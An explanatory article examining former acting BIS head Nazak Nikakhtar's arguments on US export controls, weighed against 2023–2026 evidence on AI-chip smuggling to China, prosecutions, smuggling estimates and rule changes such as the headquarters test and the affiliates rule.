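# Nazak Nikakhtar on export control enforcement and chip smuggling to China

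## Who is Nazak Nikakhtar, and what is the argument about export controls?

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade lawyer and economist who performed the duties of head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for about six months in 2019. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and enforces the controls on them. Since leaving government in 2021, Nikakhtar has argued in congressional testimony and interviews that these controls let far too much technology reach China and that the government can hardly enforce them as written. Advanced computer chips, which companies need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, have become the best-known test of that claim.

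### Career

The fullest account of Nikakhtar's career and argument is her testimony in *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023), a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing held on May 11. She started at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as an analyst in 2002 and soon moved to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's arm for trade disputes and industry policy. In 2004 she helped set up and lead its China office, and for several years she audited foreign companies and their affiliates (companies tied to them by ownership, shared management or close business links). That work influenced her later argument, in which she often presents the trade side of Commerce as a model for BIS.

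After working in private practice, Nikakhtar returned to Commerce in March 2018 as Assistant Secretary for Industry and Analysis and stayed in that post until 2021. In early March 2019 she also took on the top job at BIS, according to FreightWaves' *Trump nominates BIS undersecretary*, and President Trump nominated her for it the next month. She gave up the BIS duties in late August, still unconfirmed. Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019) reported that neither she nor the department gave a reason. Two senators had refused to advance her nomination until they saw a report on auto imports to which she had contributed. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that divisions inside BIS may have hamstrung Nikakhtar, who was already known as a China hawk. She is sometimes called a "former Under Secretary", but she did that job for half a year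 without the Senate confirming her for it. During that time, in May 2019, BIS restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

As of July 2026, Nikakhtar chairs the national security practice at the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. She testifies in a personal capacity, and in a footnote to her 2023 statement she separates her views from those of the firm and its clients. The disclaimer is relevant because her practice includes advising large companies on export licenses and investigating possible violations for them.

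### How the United States controls a chip export

Congress gave BIS permanent authority over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to sell a chip abroad must first classify it. The Commerce Control List describes sensitive items by technical specification, each under its own code, so a chip's measured performance can determine whether it falls under a controlled entry. Items within BIS's jurisdiction that match no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99, and companies can ship them to most buyers without a license. The seller must also check the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Together with the classification, these determine whether the sale needs a license, qualifies for an exception, or needs no license.

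When a sale does need a license, officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. The policy for that kind of case may be a presumption of denial (refusal unless the applicant shows strong grounds), case-by-case review or a presumption of approval. In 2021 they approved 86% of 41,446 applications, denied 1.7% and returned the rest without a decision. These totals are a poor guide to licensing for China, because the category with the most approvals was military aircraft and related items, which a US arms embargo keeps from China.

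The Entity List restricts exports based on the buyer rather than the item. An interagency committee can add a foreign organization by majority vote when it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organization threatens US national security or foreign policy interests, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Exports to a listed organization can require a license even for ordinary EAR99 items. In May 2023 Nikakhtar counted roughly 2,404 entities on the list, 586 of them Chinese. Because listing imposes a license requirement rather than a ban, its effect depends on how officials handle license applications.

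BIS divides this work between two arms, each under its own assistant secretary. Export Administration handles licensing. Export Enforcement looks for violations, and its officers carry out end-use checks (visits to foreign buyers to confirm who has an item and how they are using it).

The present chip controls date from October 7, 2022, when BIS began to require licenses to send China certain leading-edge chips or the equipment to make them, and for Americans to help produce such chips there. In November 2023 it extended the chip requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and it restated this in guidance on May 31, 2026, Quartz (2026) reported. Between those dates, policy loosened. Trump confirmed in August 2025 that the chip designers Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licenses, according to Fortune (2025). A January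 2026 rule made it possible to get licenses for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, on condition of security procedures at the customer and independent testing in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Morgan Lewis's *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) explains that exporters may send China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a chip that they ship to American customers. On November 16, 2026, BIS tightened policy again with a rule on remote access, the use of chips in foreign data centers over the internet. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era licensing scheme that BIS had declined to enforce since May 2025, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from Nikakhtar's own firm.

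### The argument

Nikakhtar argues that export controls cover too little. In 2023 she told the House that only about 0.4% of US exports worldwide, and 0.7% of those to China, require a license. She blames lobbying by companies that want access to the Chinese market, which she says leads officials to write "nuanced" rules that restrict little and exempt a lot. The 0.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because total exports to China include soybeans, fuel and many other goods that nobody proposes to control. Her specific examples are stronger evidence. New technologies that BIS has not yet put on the control list fall into the EAR99 category, where the requirements for most buyers are the same as for tables and chairs. The October 2022 rules restricted chipmaking equipment only for the most advanced production, although she says most of this equipment can switch between advanced and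 older chips with minor adjustments.

She also holds that evasion is routine and that the Chinese state supports it. She says Chinese companies buy through intermediaries that the rules do not cover, or simply break the rules. She expects this of every company, including private ones, because of Chinese law. She told GZERO (2024) that China's national security and anti-sanctions laws require companies there not to comply with US national security laws, and that whatever America exports will therefore "inevitably" reach dangerous hands. That conclusion is too strong, because a law that lets Beijing compel a company shows only that any shipment *could* end up with the army. But that possibility is enough to support her policy if US officials cannot tell the safe buyers from the others.

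Verification is central to her case. In 2023, Nikakhtar called enforcement "nearly impossible", citing the size of Chinese industry, the government's elaborate methods of circumvention and its opaque regulatory system. American inspectors depend on the Chinese government for access. If they cannot establish where a chip went, the conditions attached to its license have little effect.

For China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, Nikakhtar wants a presumption of denial on sensitive technology, a much longer Entity List that includes affiliates, and fewer exemptions. She would pair this with looser rules for allies than they have now, because she expects companies to replace sales lost in China with sales to friendly countries that are building their own chip industries.

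This puts her at odds with an older doctrine called "run faster", under which American companies sell to China and spend the proceeds on staying ahead. Nikakhtar argues that Chinese subsidies are far larger than anything a US company could earn there, and that a buyer of finished technology skips the years of trial and error its inventor went through. She rejects the warning that strict controls would drive companies abroad, arguing that no other country offers the same legal protection, stability and infrastructure. Wessner (2026) is less hopeful about controls. He argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and he would pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Nikakhtar also wants that investment, but she and Wessner disagree about how broad the restrictions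 should be.

### Gaps, evasion and weak enforcement

Much of this argument depends on the word "circumvention", which Nikakhtar uses for several different failures. One is a lawful gap, where the rules permit a transaction that defeats their purpose. Another is illegal evasion, where someone breaks a rule and hides it, for instance when a licensed buyer secretly passes chips to a company on the Entity List. A third is weak enforcement, where BIS fails to detect the violation or detects it but does not punish it.

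A sale that was once a gap in the rules can later become an enforcement problem. For example, a dealer might sell restricted AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Before November 2023, the chip rules generally did not require a license for such a sale. Now they do, and a dealer who ships without one breaks the law. If BIS never learns of the shipment, that is an enforcement failure, and rewriting the rule again will not fix it.

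The case of Honor, a phone maker Nikakhtar describes as a Huawei affiliate, shows how the headings overlap. She told the House that Honor had helped Huawei get around its 2019 listing, and she found it astounding that BIS had not listed Honor too. But because Honor was not on the list, selling to it was generally legal. Only a prohibited transfer from Honor to Huawei would have been a violation, and investigators would be needed to prove that one had occurred.

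Nikakhtar treats lawful workarounds and smuggling together because, if one government directs both, the legal distinction matters less to American security than the technology that gets through. She told GZERO that broader rules leave fewer avenues open. Such rules also require BIS to police trade that was previously legal. Exporters with legal departments will probably obey them, but smugglers will not, so broader rules work best on legal gaps. That leaves open what happens to evasion if enforcement really is close to impossible.

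### The record from 2019 to 2026

Nikakhtar's argument was much gentler when she was the nominee to lead BIS. In *Prepared Statement of Nazak Nikakhtar*, Nikakhtar (2019) warned senators about illicit procurement and about transshipment, the routing of goods through third countries. She had begun working with allies on wider end-use checks. But she made coordination with other governments central, promised to seek industry's views, and called the department's career civil servants "the pillars that shape our government". Nominees have reasons to be diplomatic, and Reuters' sources were already saying that her security priorities often put her at odds with industry.

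In May 2022, Nikakhtar dropped the emphasis on diplomacy and told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Washington should stop waiting for allies and impose controls alone where necessary. She cited Huawei as proof. American companies had predicted that foreign rivals would take over their sales. Instead, she said, allied countries quietly cut back too, without any legal obligation, and Huawei's smartphone business collapsed. But some foreign suppliers withdrew because US rules applied to them. In 2020, BIS had extended its license requirement to many foreign-made chips produced for Huawei with American technology.

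In her 2022 testimony, Nikakhtar had already called for refusing licenses where inspectors cannot work freely and suggested borrowing definitions of affiliation from trade law. Testifying before the House a year later, she expanded these proposals into a program with more than a dozen headings, from public nominations for the Entity List to limits on university research, and criticized the new chip rules. In August 2024, she credited the Biden administration with trying but told GZERO that American and allied controls remained "very porous".

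In September 2024, Nikakhtar told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, why she thought the rules stay narrow. Speaking alongside the former Biden official Peter Harrell, she said career officials had long believed their main purpose was to promote exports, including technology. After two decades of faith in open trade, she said, they had come to believe that industry was usually right, and they now changed course only cautiously. She again cited Huawei. After listing the company, the government moved most Huawei license applications to case-by-case review, which she said has an approval rate above 99%.

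Her own 2023 figures do not quite support that number. From 2017 to 2021, BIS never approved more than 86.3% of all applications. The share reaches 98 or 99% only if applications returned without action are excluded, and the figures cover every destination, not just Huawei. The evidence about the culture is one insider's impression, which is harsher than the one she gave the Senate in 2019. That impression does fit a feature of the system that she had criticized in 2023. When agencies disagree over a license, the dispute can go to a committee led by the assistant secretary for Export Administration, on which the assistant secretary for Export Enforcement has no seat. Nikakhtar wanted the Under Secretary to lead the committee and the National Security Council to break ties.

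Career habits cannot explain everything, though. In the same interview, she faulted presidents for giving agencies vague goals and letting cabinet members fight over them. The revenue-sharing deal of August 2025 came from the president. Jennifer Lind, a Dartmouth political scientist, told Fortune that it suggested "political whim" determined which exports were permitted.

Nikakhtar's detailed statements on chips predate that deal and the H200 and remote-access rules that followed it. In July 2026, she commented on a Pentagon list of problematic foreign universities. In remarks that Wiley republished as *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286* (2026), she said that when the government first uses a legal power of this type, it tends to pick targets it can easily justify, gauge the litigation risk and industry's reaction, and widen the restrictions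 later. That account is more forgiving of narrow rules than her statement to Congress in 2023 that fear of litigation should play no part in the government's decisions.

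## How do banned chips reach China, and does the evidence bear Nikakhtar out?

In May 2023, Nikakhtar said that middlemen buy for customers who cannot legally have the technology, that unlisted companies pass goods to listed ones, and that some of the technology travels on to Russia and Iran, where it ends up in weapons and aircraft. She said little about smuggled AI chips, and hardly anyone had yet seen a large trade in them. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, told the House science committee that there is no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. That month CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that a few hundred controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. By mid-2024, according to Allen, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.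 The chip cases are a fair test of Nikakhtar's account because she gave it before most of them happened.

### Does Chinese law compel evasion?

When Nikakhtar told the House that Chinese law makes evasion compulsory, she cited no article, and the most relevant provisions are narrower than that.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. An intelligence officer could use it to demand a chip from a company that has one, but it does not require companies to buy banned servers for their own use.

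Article 12 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law comes closer to what Nikakhtar described. It forbids organizations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state imposes on Chinese citizens or organizations, and it lets the injured party sue. A Chinese distributor that refuses to supply Huawei because of the Entity List might well break this law. But the article does not order anyone to smuggle. Rules that China's commerce ministry issued in January 2021 also suggest that companies have no general duty to ignore American controls. The rules allow the ministry to forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure, and they allow companies to apply for an exemption. Such orders would be largely unnecessary if every company already had that duty.

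The legal texts therefore support a weaker claim than hers, that Chinese law can punish a company for complying with American controls and does little to stop the trade. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Nikakhtar made a better argument to the Senate in 2022, when she said that the Communist Party routinely places officials inside private firms. A company with such officials may be unable to refuse a request, whatever the law requires. But that is a claim about political power, and it needs evidence that officials made such requests.

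### Three prosecutions

In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals and two US citizens who allegedly used a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, to move hundreds of chips through Malaysia to China without export licenses (Bloomberg Law, *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China*, 2025). A domestic front is useful because a sale inside the United States generally needs no export license, so the seller has less reason to ask questions. Prosecutors say that 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, went to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the route also included Thailand (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). Law enforcement stopped two more attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other 50 H200s. In May 2026 the government was still seeking forfeiture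 of the H200s.

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on December 8, 2025, exposed a similar trick on a larger scale. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, owned a Houston shell company called Hao Global. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million. Two Chinese companies paid for them through intermediaries in five places, including Thailand and Taiwan. For the first order, Hsu told Lenovo that the customer was American, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the chips in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

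BIS agents intercepted the next shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, so the group switched to warehouses around New York. Workers there allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipments left for Canada as "adapters". In May somebody told investigators about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, unknowingly wired a $1 million ransom to a government account, and sent three trucks to collect the goods.

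Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and as of early 2026 were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. The $160 million covers both attempted and completed exports. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of what Hsu agreed to buy. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) points out that on the day the department announced the case, Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the smuggled chips, to approved Chinese customers.

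The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

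The men allegedly filled the company's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to satisfy auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a security camera filmed the broker and an associate preparing the replicas. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. Allen had already described a similar tactic, citing a December 2024 investigation in which smugglers copied serial numbers onto other machines when they heard inspectors were coming.

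The $2.5 billion usually cited in this case is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a firm number on only part of the diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They say most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI assumes a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the charges became public. Super Micro is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when the department announced the indictment.

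Nikakhtar was right about intermediaries, and Hsu's guilty plea confirms one example. But she placed the middlemen inside China, and in these cases the deception happens before the chips get there, sometimes in the United States. This is partly because the chip rules require a license to send the most advanced chips to anyone in China, so an unlisted Chinese company is no longer much use as a buyer and smugglers need a front somewhere else.

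The cases give less support to her legal premise. The Justice Department's account of the Super Micro scheme describes brokers and executives chasing revenue and mentions no order from Beijing. Liaw is an American citizen living in California, and no Chinese statute obliged him to do anything. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that monitors gray markets in chips, gave Gerut a simpler explanation: "The money is just too good." Epoch AI estimates that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

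Some attempts fail. Three people arrested in March 2026 allegedly invented buyers in Thailand for a $170 million order of 750 servers. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase and that a second order for 500 servers also failed.

### Who ends up with the chips?

Nikakhtar worries most about the Chinese military, listed companies and governments such as Russia's. Criminal charges provide little information about these final users, because prosecutors need to prove only that the chips went to China without a license. Public records provide some of that information. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, reviewed Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips came through companies without proper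 credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.

This is the closest match to the middlemen Nikakhtar described, although procurement records don't show how a chip crossed the border. C4ADS traced routes using trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate records, and identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Its totals are tiny compared with the Super Micro case, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents, which would exclude any that a smuggler declared as "adapters".

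Small quantities can still matter. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the enormous clusters companies need to develop leading AI models, but that research institutes and military users often run simulations on much smaller ones. Nvidia replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and that it would make no sense for the army to depend on American technology. The purchases C4ADS identified weaken that reply, because institutions with defense ties were still buying restricted American chips in 2025, though the purchases don't show how the institutions used the chips.

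There is good evidence for Nikakhtar's claim about Russia, but it concerns chips other than AI chips. Gerut cites a September 2024 Senate subcommittee report that found American technology in Russian weapons frequently moves through Chinese smuggling networks. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% of them to the United States. Many of these parts are cheap and common, such as the microcontrollers found in cars and household electronics, which makes them much harder to control than a rack of AI servers. None of the three AI chip prosecutions involves onward shipment to Russia or Iran. The published charges also don't describe an unlisted Chinese company passing AI chips to a listed one, as Nikakhtar said Honor had done for Huawei.

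### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

The biggest open question concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company. Bloomberg, which Epoch AI quotes, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued machines equivalent to some 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

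The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

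Two sources told Reuters that, on the evidence so far, Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset, meaning someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Investigators have not publicly shown that Chinese intelligence helped arrange the purchases, which would be the evidence of state direction that the prosecutions lack. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and in November 2026 it announced that it was investigating its own export practices, as AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported.

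Nvidia long insisted that there was "no evidence of chip diversion", a phrase Tom's Hardware quoted in a report on Chinese companies training models in Malaysia. After the Super Micro charges, a spokesperson instead told Axios, in *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, that diversion was "a losing proposition" because Nvidia does not service or support diverted systems. That may be a reason for buyers to prefer legal chips, but it does not show that they avoided smuggled ones.

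On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dropped the denial before the Senate Banking Committee, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called it his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. He said Nvidia had followed the law and that the smuggling occurred far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

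Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed. He said servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before being installed, which could account for some of the missing chips. But Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and Nvidia's top lawyer put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, almost 18 months before Huang's admission. Huang had a commercial reason to keep denying that smuggling happens, so his concession is strong evidence that it does, though it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled.

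### How many chips get through?

In the most detailed estimate, Epoch AI puts the computing power of the chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out remote access.

The researchers estimated the number in two ways. The first starts with alleged cases of diversion, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales them up to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each might sell, which gives about 700,000. The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

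Super Micro and Megaspeed also account for roughly nine-tenths of the about 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of alleged cases. No court has ruled on the Super Micro case yet, and nobody has filed American charges over Megaspeed. Epoch AI allows for this by including the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

The assumed detection rate affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI assumes that known cases make up between 10% and 80% of all diversion, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the real total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%. Counting more prosecutions cannot establish which rate is right, since a rise in cases could come from more smuggling or from better policing.

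Other estimates have the same weakness. For 2024 alone, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on smugglers getting caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port.

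Nikakhtar's claim that enforcement is "nearly impossible" is more plausible at the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, about 1.6 million, than at the low end, about 290,000. At the high end, smuggling has supplied more of China's AI computing power than legal channels have, and the authorities have missed most of it. At the low end, most of the smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or at least an investigation.

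## What can Chinese firms obtain without breaking the rules?

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent from foreign data centers, which US law generally allowed until November 2026. These companies have also had other lawful ways to get American technology, several of which Nikakhtar described to the House in 2023. BIS has since restricted these routes for advanced AI chips, but they remain open for most other goods.

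### Moving the company abroad

Nikakhtar complained that Chinese firms could avoid the October 2022 chip rules by reincorporating outside China. She offered no detailed fix, but BIS introduced one in November 2023 by basing its controls on advanced AI chips on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The test also covers firms headquartered in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

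A Shenzhen company therefore gains nothing by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. But a company that really moves its headquarters to Singapore, and has no parent in China, falls outside the test even if its founders and customers are mostly Chinese.

BIS later put its own requirement in doubt. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations and combined it with new controls on sales to every country. When BIS declined to enforce that rule a few months later, exporters began to ask whether they still had to follow the older requirement. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. On Sunday, May 31, BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement predated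 the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

Officials and analysts disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a week of argument inside the Trump administration over that question, and over whether companies had used the gap to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the department had partially suspended its controls for a year. Trade lawyers told the South China Morning Post that the guidance was more a clarification than a new curb, as Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

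BIS has the better legal argument, because it had waived only what the Diffusion Rule added. But an exporter who looked up the requirement in late 2025 would have found it in a section that BIS had said it was not fully enforcing. The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using the chips they had. FDD takes this as a sign that American firms had made illegal sales, but BIS might have wanted to reassure operators even if there had been none. FDD concedes that the number of chips sold this way is unclear.

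In a less well-known complaint, Nikakhtar told the House that only an engineer could reliably work out what the controls cover, and she asked BIS to publish a plain description of each entry. The episode supports her complaint, since officials in 2026 could not agree among themselves about one of their most important controls.

### Unlisted affiliates

The Entity List names organizations one at a time, and a listed company's subsidiary generally escapes the restrictions unless BIS lists it too. Nikakhtar wants to close this gap with tests the Commerce Department already uses in trade cases, which typically treat a 25% stake as control and a 5% stake as affiliation. BIS would list as many companies above these thresholds as it could find. It would also issue a regulation that automatically covered companies with looser ties, such as shared directors, family links or a close supplier relationship,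 and exporters would have to identify those companies themselves.

In September 2025, BIS adopted a milder version, the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Suppose a listed company holds 30% of a Chinese firm that wants to buy ordinary American laboratory equipment. Nikakhtar would treat that stake as control, so the seller would need a license. Under the Affiliates Rule, the stake alone would not trigger the license requirement.

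| Listed company's stake in the buyer | Nikakhtar's test | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Covered only if other ties show affiliation | Not covered | Covered only if BIS lists the buyer |
| 10% | Covered as an affiliate | Not covered | Covered only if BIS lists the buyer |
| 30% | Covered as controlled | Not covered | Covered only if BIS lists the buyer |
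| 60% | Covered as controlled | Covered | Covered only if BIS lists the buyer |

Nikakhtar would list affiliates as well as controlled companies, so her effective ownership threshold is 5%, compared with the 50% BIS chose. Her proposal still might not cover Honor, her main example. Huawei sold Honor in 2020 and said it would keep no shares, so a test based on Huawei's stake would not apply. Only the test of business ties could, and BIS would need evidence that those ties continued after the sale.

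Her proposal would also be hard for exporters to follow. She says that many of them know their markets well enough to spot an affiliate, and she compares the work to checking for companies related to those on the Treasury Department's sanctions list. But Treasury's ownership rule also uses a 50% threshold. A 5% stake is much easier to hide behind several layers of companies, and family ties between managers may not appear in any public record. Commerce officials can audit a foreign company's books in a trade case, but a chip distributor can't.

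Nikakhtar would let an exporter with doubts about a buyer ask for a signed certification or give up the sale. The certification is a weak safeguard by her own account, because she told the Senate in 2022 that Chinese companies are notorious for falsifying records. A cautious exporter would probably stop selling to anyone whose ownership was unclear. Nikakhtar might welcome that, but some harmless buyers would lose their supplies and some American firms would lose sales. BIS's official estimate of 29.7 minutes per license application covers filling in the form, but not these losses or the time spent tracing owners.

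Chinese retaliation stopped the Affiliates Rule. Tan (2026), a Carnegie Endowment researcher, writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that China responded to the rule and to US tariffs with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, and that the two governments then agreed to a one-year truce. BIS suspended the rule on November 10, 2025. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

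Nikakhtar had warned of this danger in the same 2022 testimony. She said the United States depended on China for 80% of its critical minerals and would need at least three to five years to build up its own mining and processing. The retaliation proved her right about China's leverage, but it also made her remedy harder to carry out. Her 2023 program does not explain how Washington should impose much broader controls before the country has built up its own mineral supply.

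The suspension matters less for the most advanced AI chips, because the headquarters test already covers a listed Chinese company's subsidiaries. It matters more for less powerful chips, manufacturing equipment and ordinary goods, which an unlisted affiliate may be able to buy without a license.

### Chips inside other products and goods made abroad

Nikakhtar also described a gaming computer that contains highly sensitive chips. If the computer itself is not on the control list, a company can ship it to most Chinese buyers without a license, even when the chips would need one if sold separately. Under the State Department's "see-through" rule for military exports, a controlled part still needs a license after someone builds it into a larger product. Nikakhtar wants the same principle for dual-use goods going to countries such as China.

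Her example does not work for top AI chips, because BIS controls computers that contain them under separate entries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (June 2026) confirmed that the headquarters test covers these computers too. This is why smugglers of complete servers, such as those in the Super Micro case, are accused of breaking the law rather than exploiting a gap. Her example is stronger for sensitive chips that have no matching entry for the finished product.

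Chinese firms can also buy some foreign-made goods that contain controlled American parts. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under American controls when controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For example, a European company could send China a $100,000 machine containing $20,000 of controlled American parts without a US license, unless another rule applied, but it couldn't send the machine to Iran without one. Nikakhtar wants a lower threshold for sensitive items going to China, though she didn't propose a number.

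The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product is made, so a Taiwanese chip with no American parts can still need a US license because its maker used American software or equipment. Nikakhtar objected that the general version of this rule is too narrow. It applies only when the American technology falls within a small set of controls, the finished product would face certain controls in the United States, and the product is going to one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia. She would require a license whenever the maker used controlled American technology and the product would be controlled for any reason if made in the United States.

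BIS has preferred to write separate versions of the rule for particular targets. It had already written them for Huawei and, in October 2022, for advanced computing chips, so Nikakhtar's description of the general rule made the chip controls sound weaker than they were. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more versions and revised the controls on chipmaking equipment.

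The case for going further is weaker for ordinary components than for AI chips. Few companies can replace the American technology behind a leading AI chip, but a manufacturer that can replace an ordinary American part may do so to escape American law. The American supplier would then lose the sale, and Washington would lose control over the product. Nikakhtar would limit her changes to adversary countries, but a European company that sells the same machine worldwide might still redesign it for all markets to keep its Chinese customers.

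### Does the 0.7% figure show that the controls are too weak?

Nikakhtar treats the fact that only 0.7% of US exports to China need a license as proof that the rules restrict very little. But the total includes soybeans and fuel, and it counts only goods that the United States actually exported. If the United States sent China $1,000 worth of goods, $7 of them under license, and BIS then refused every license, the share would fall from 0.7% to zero even though the controls had become stricter.

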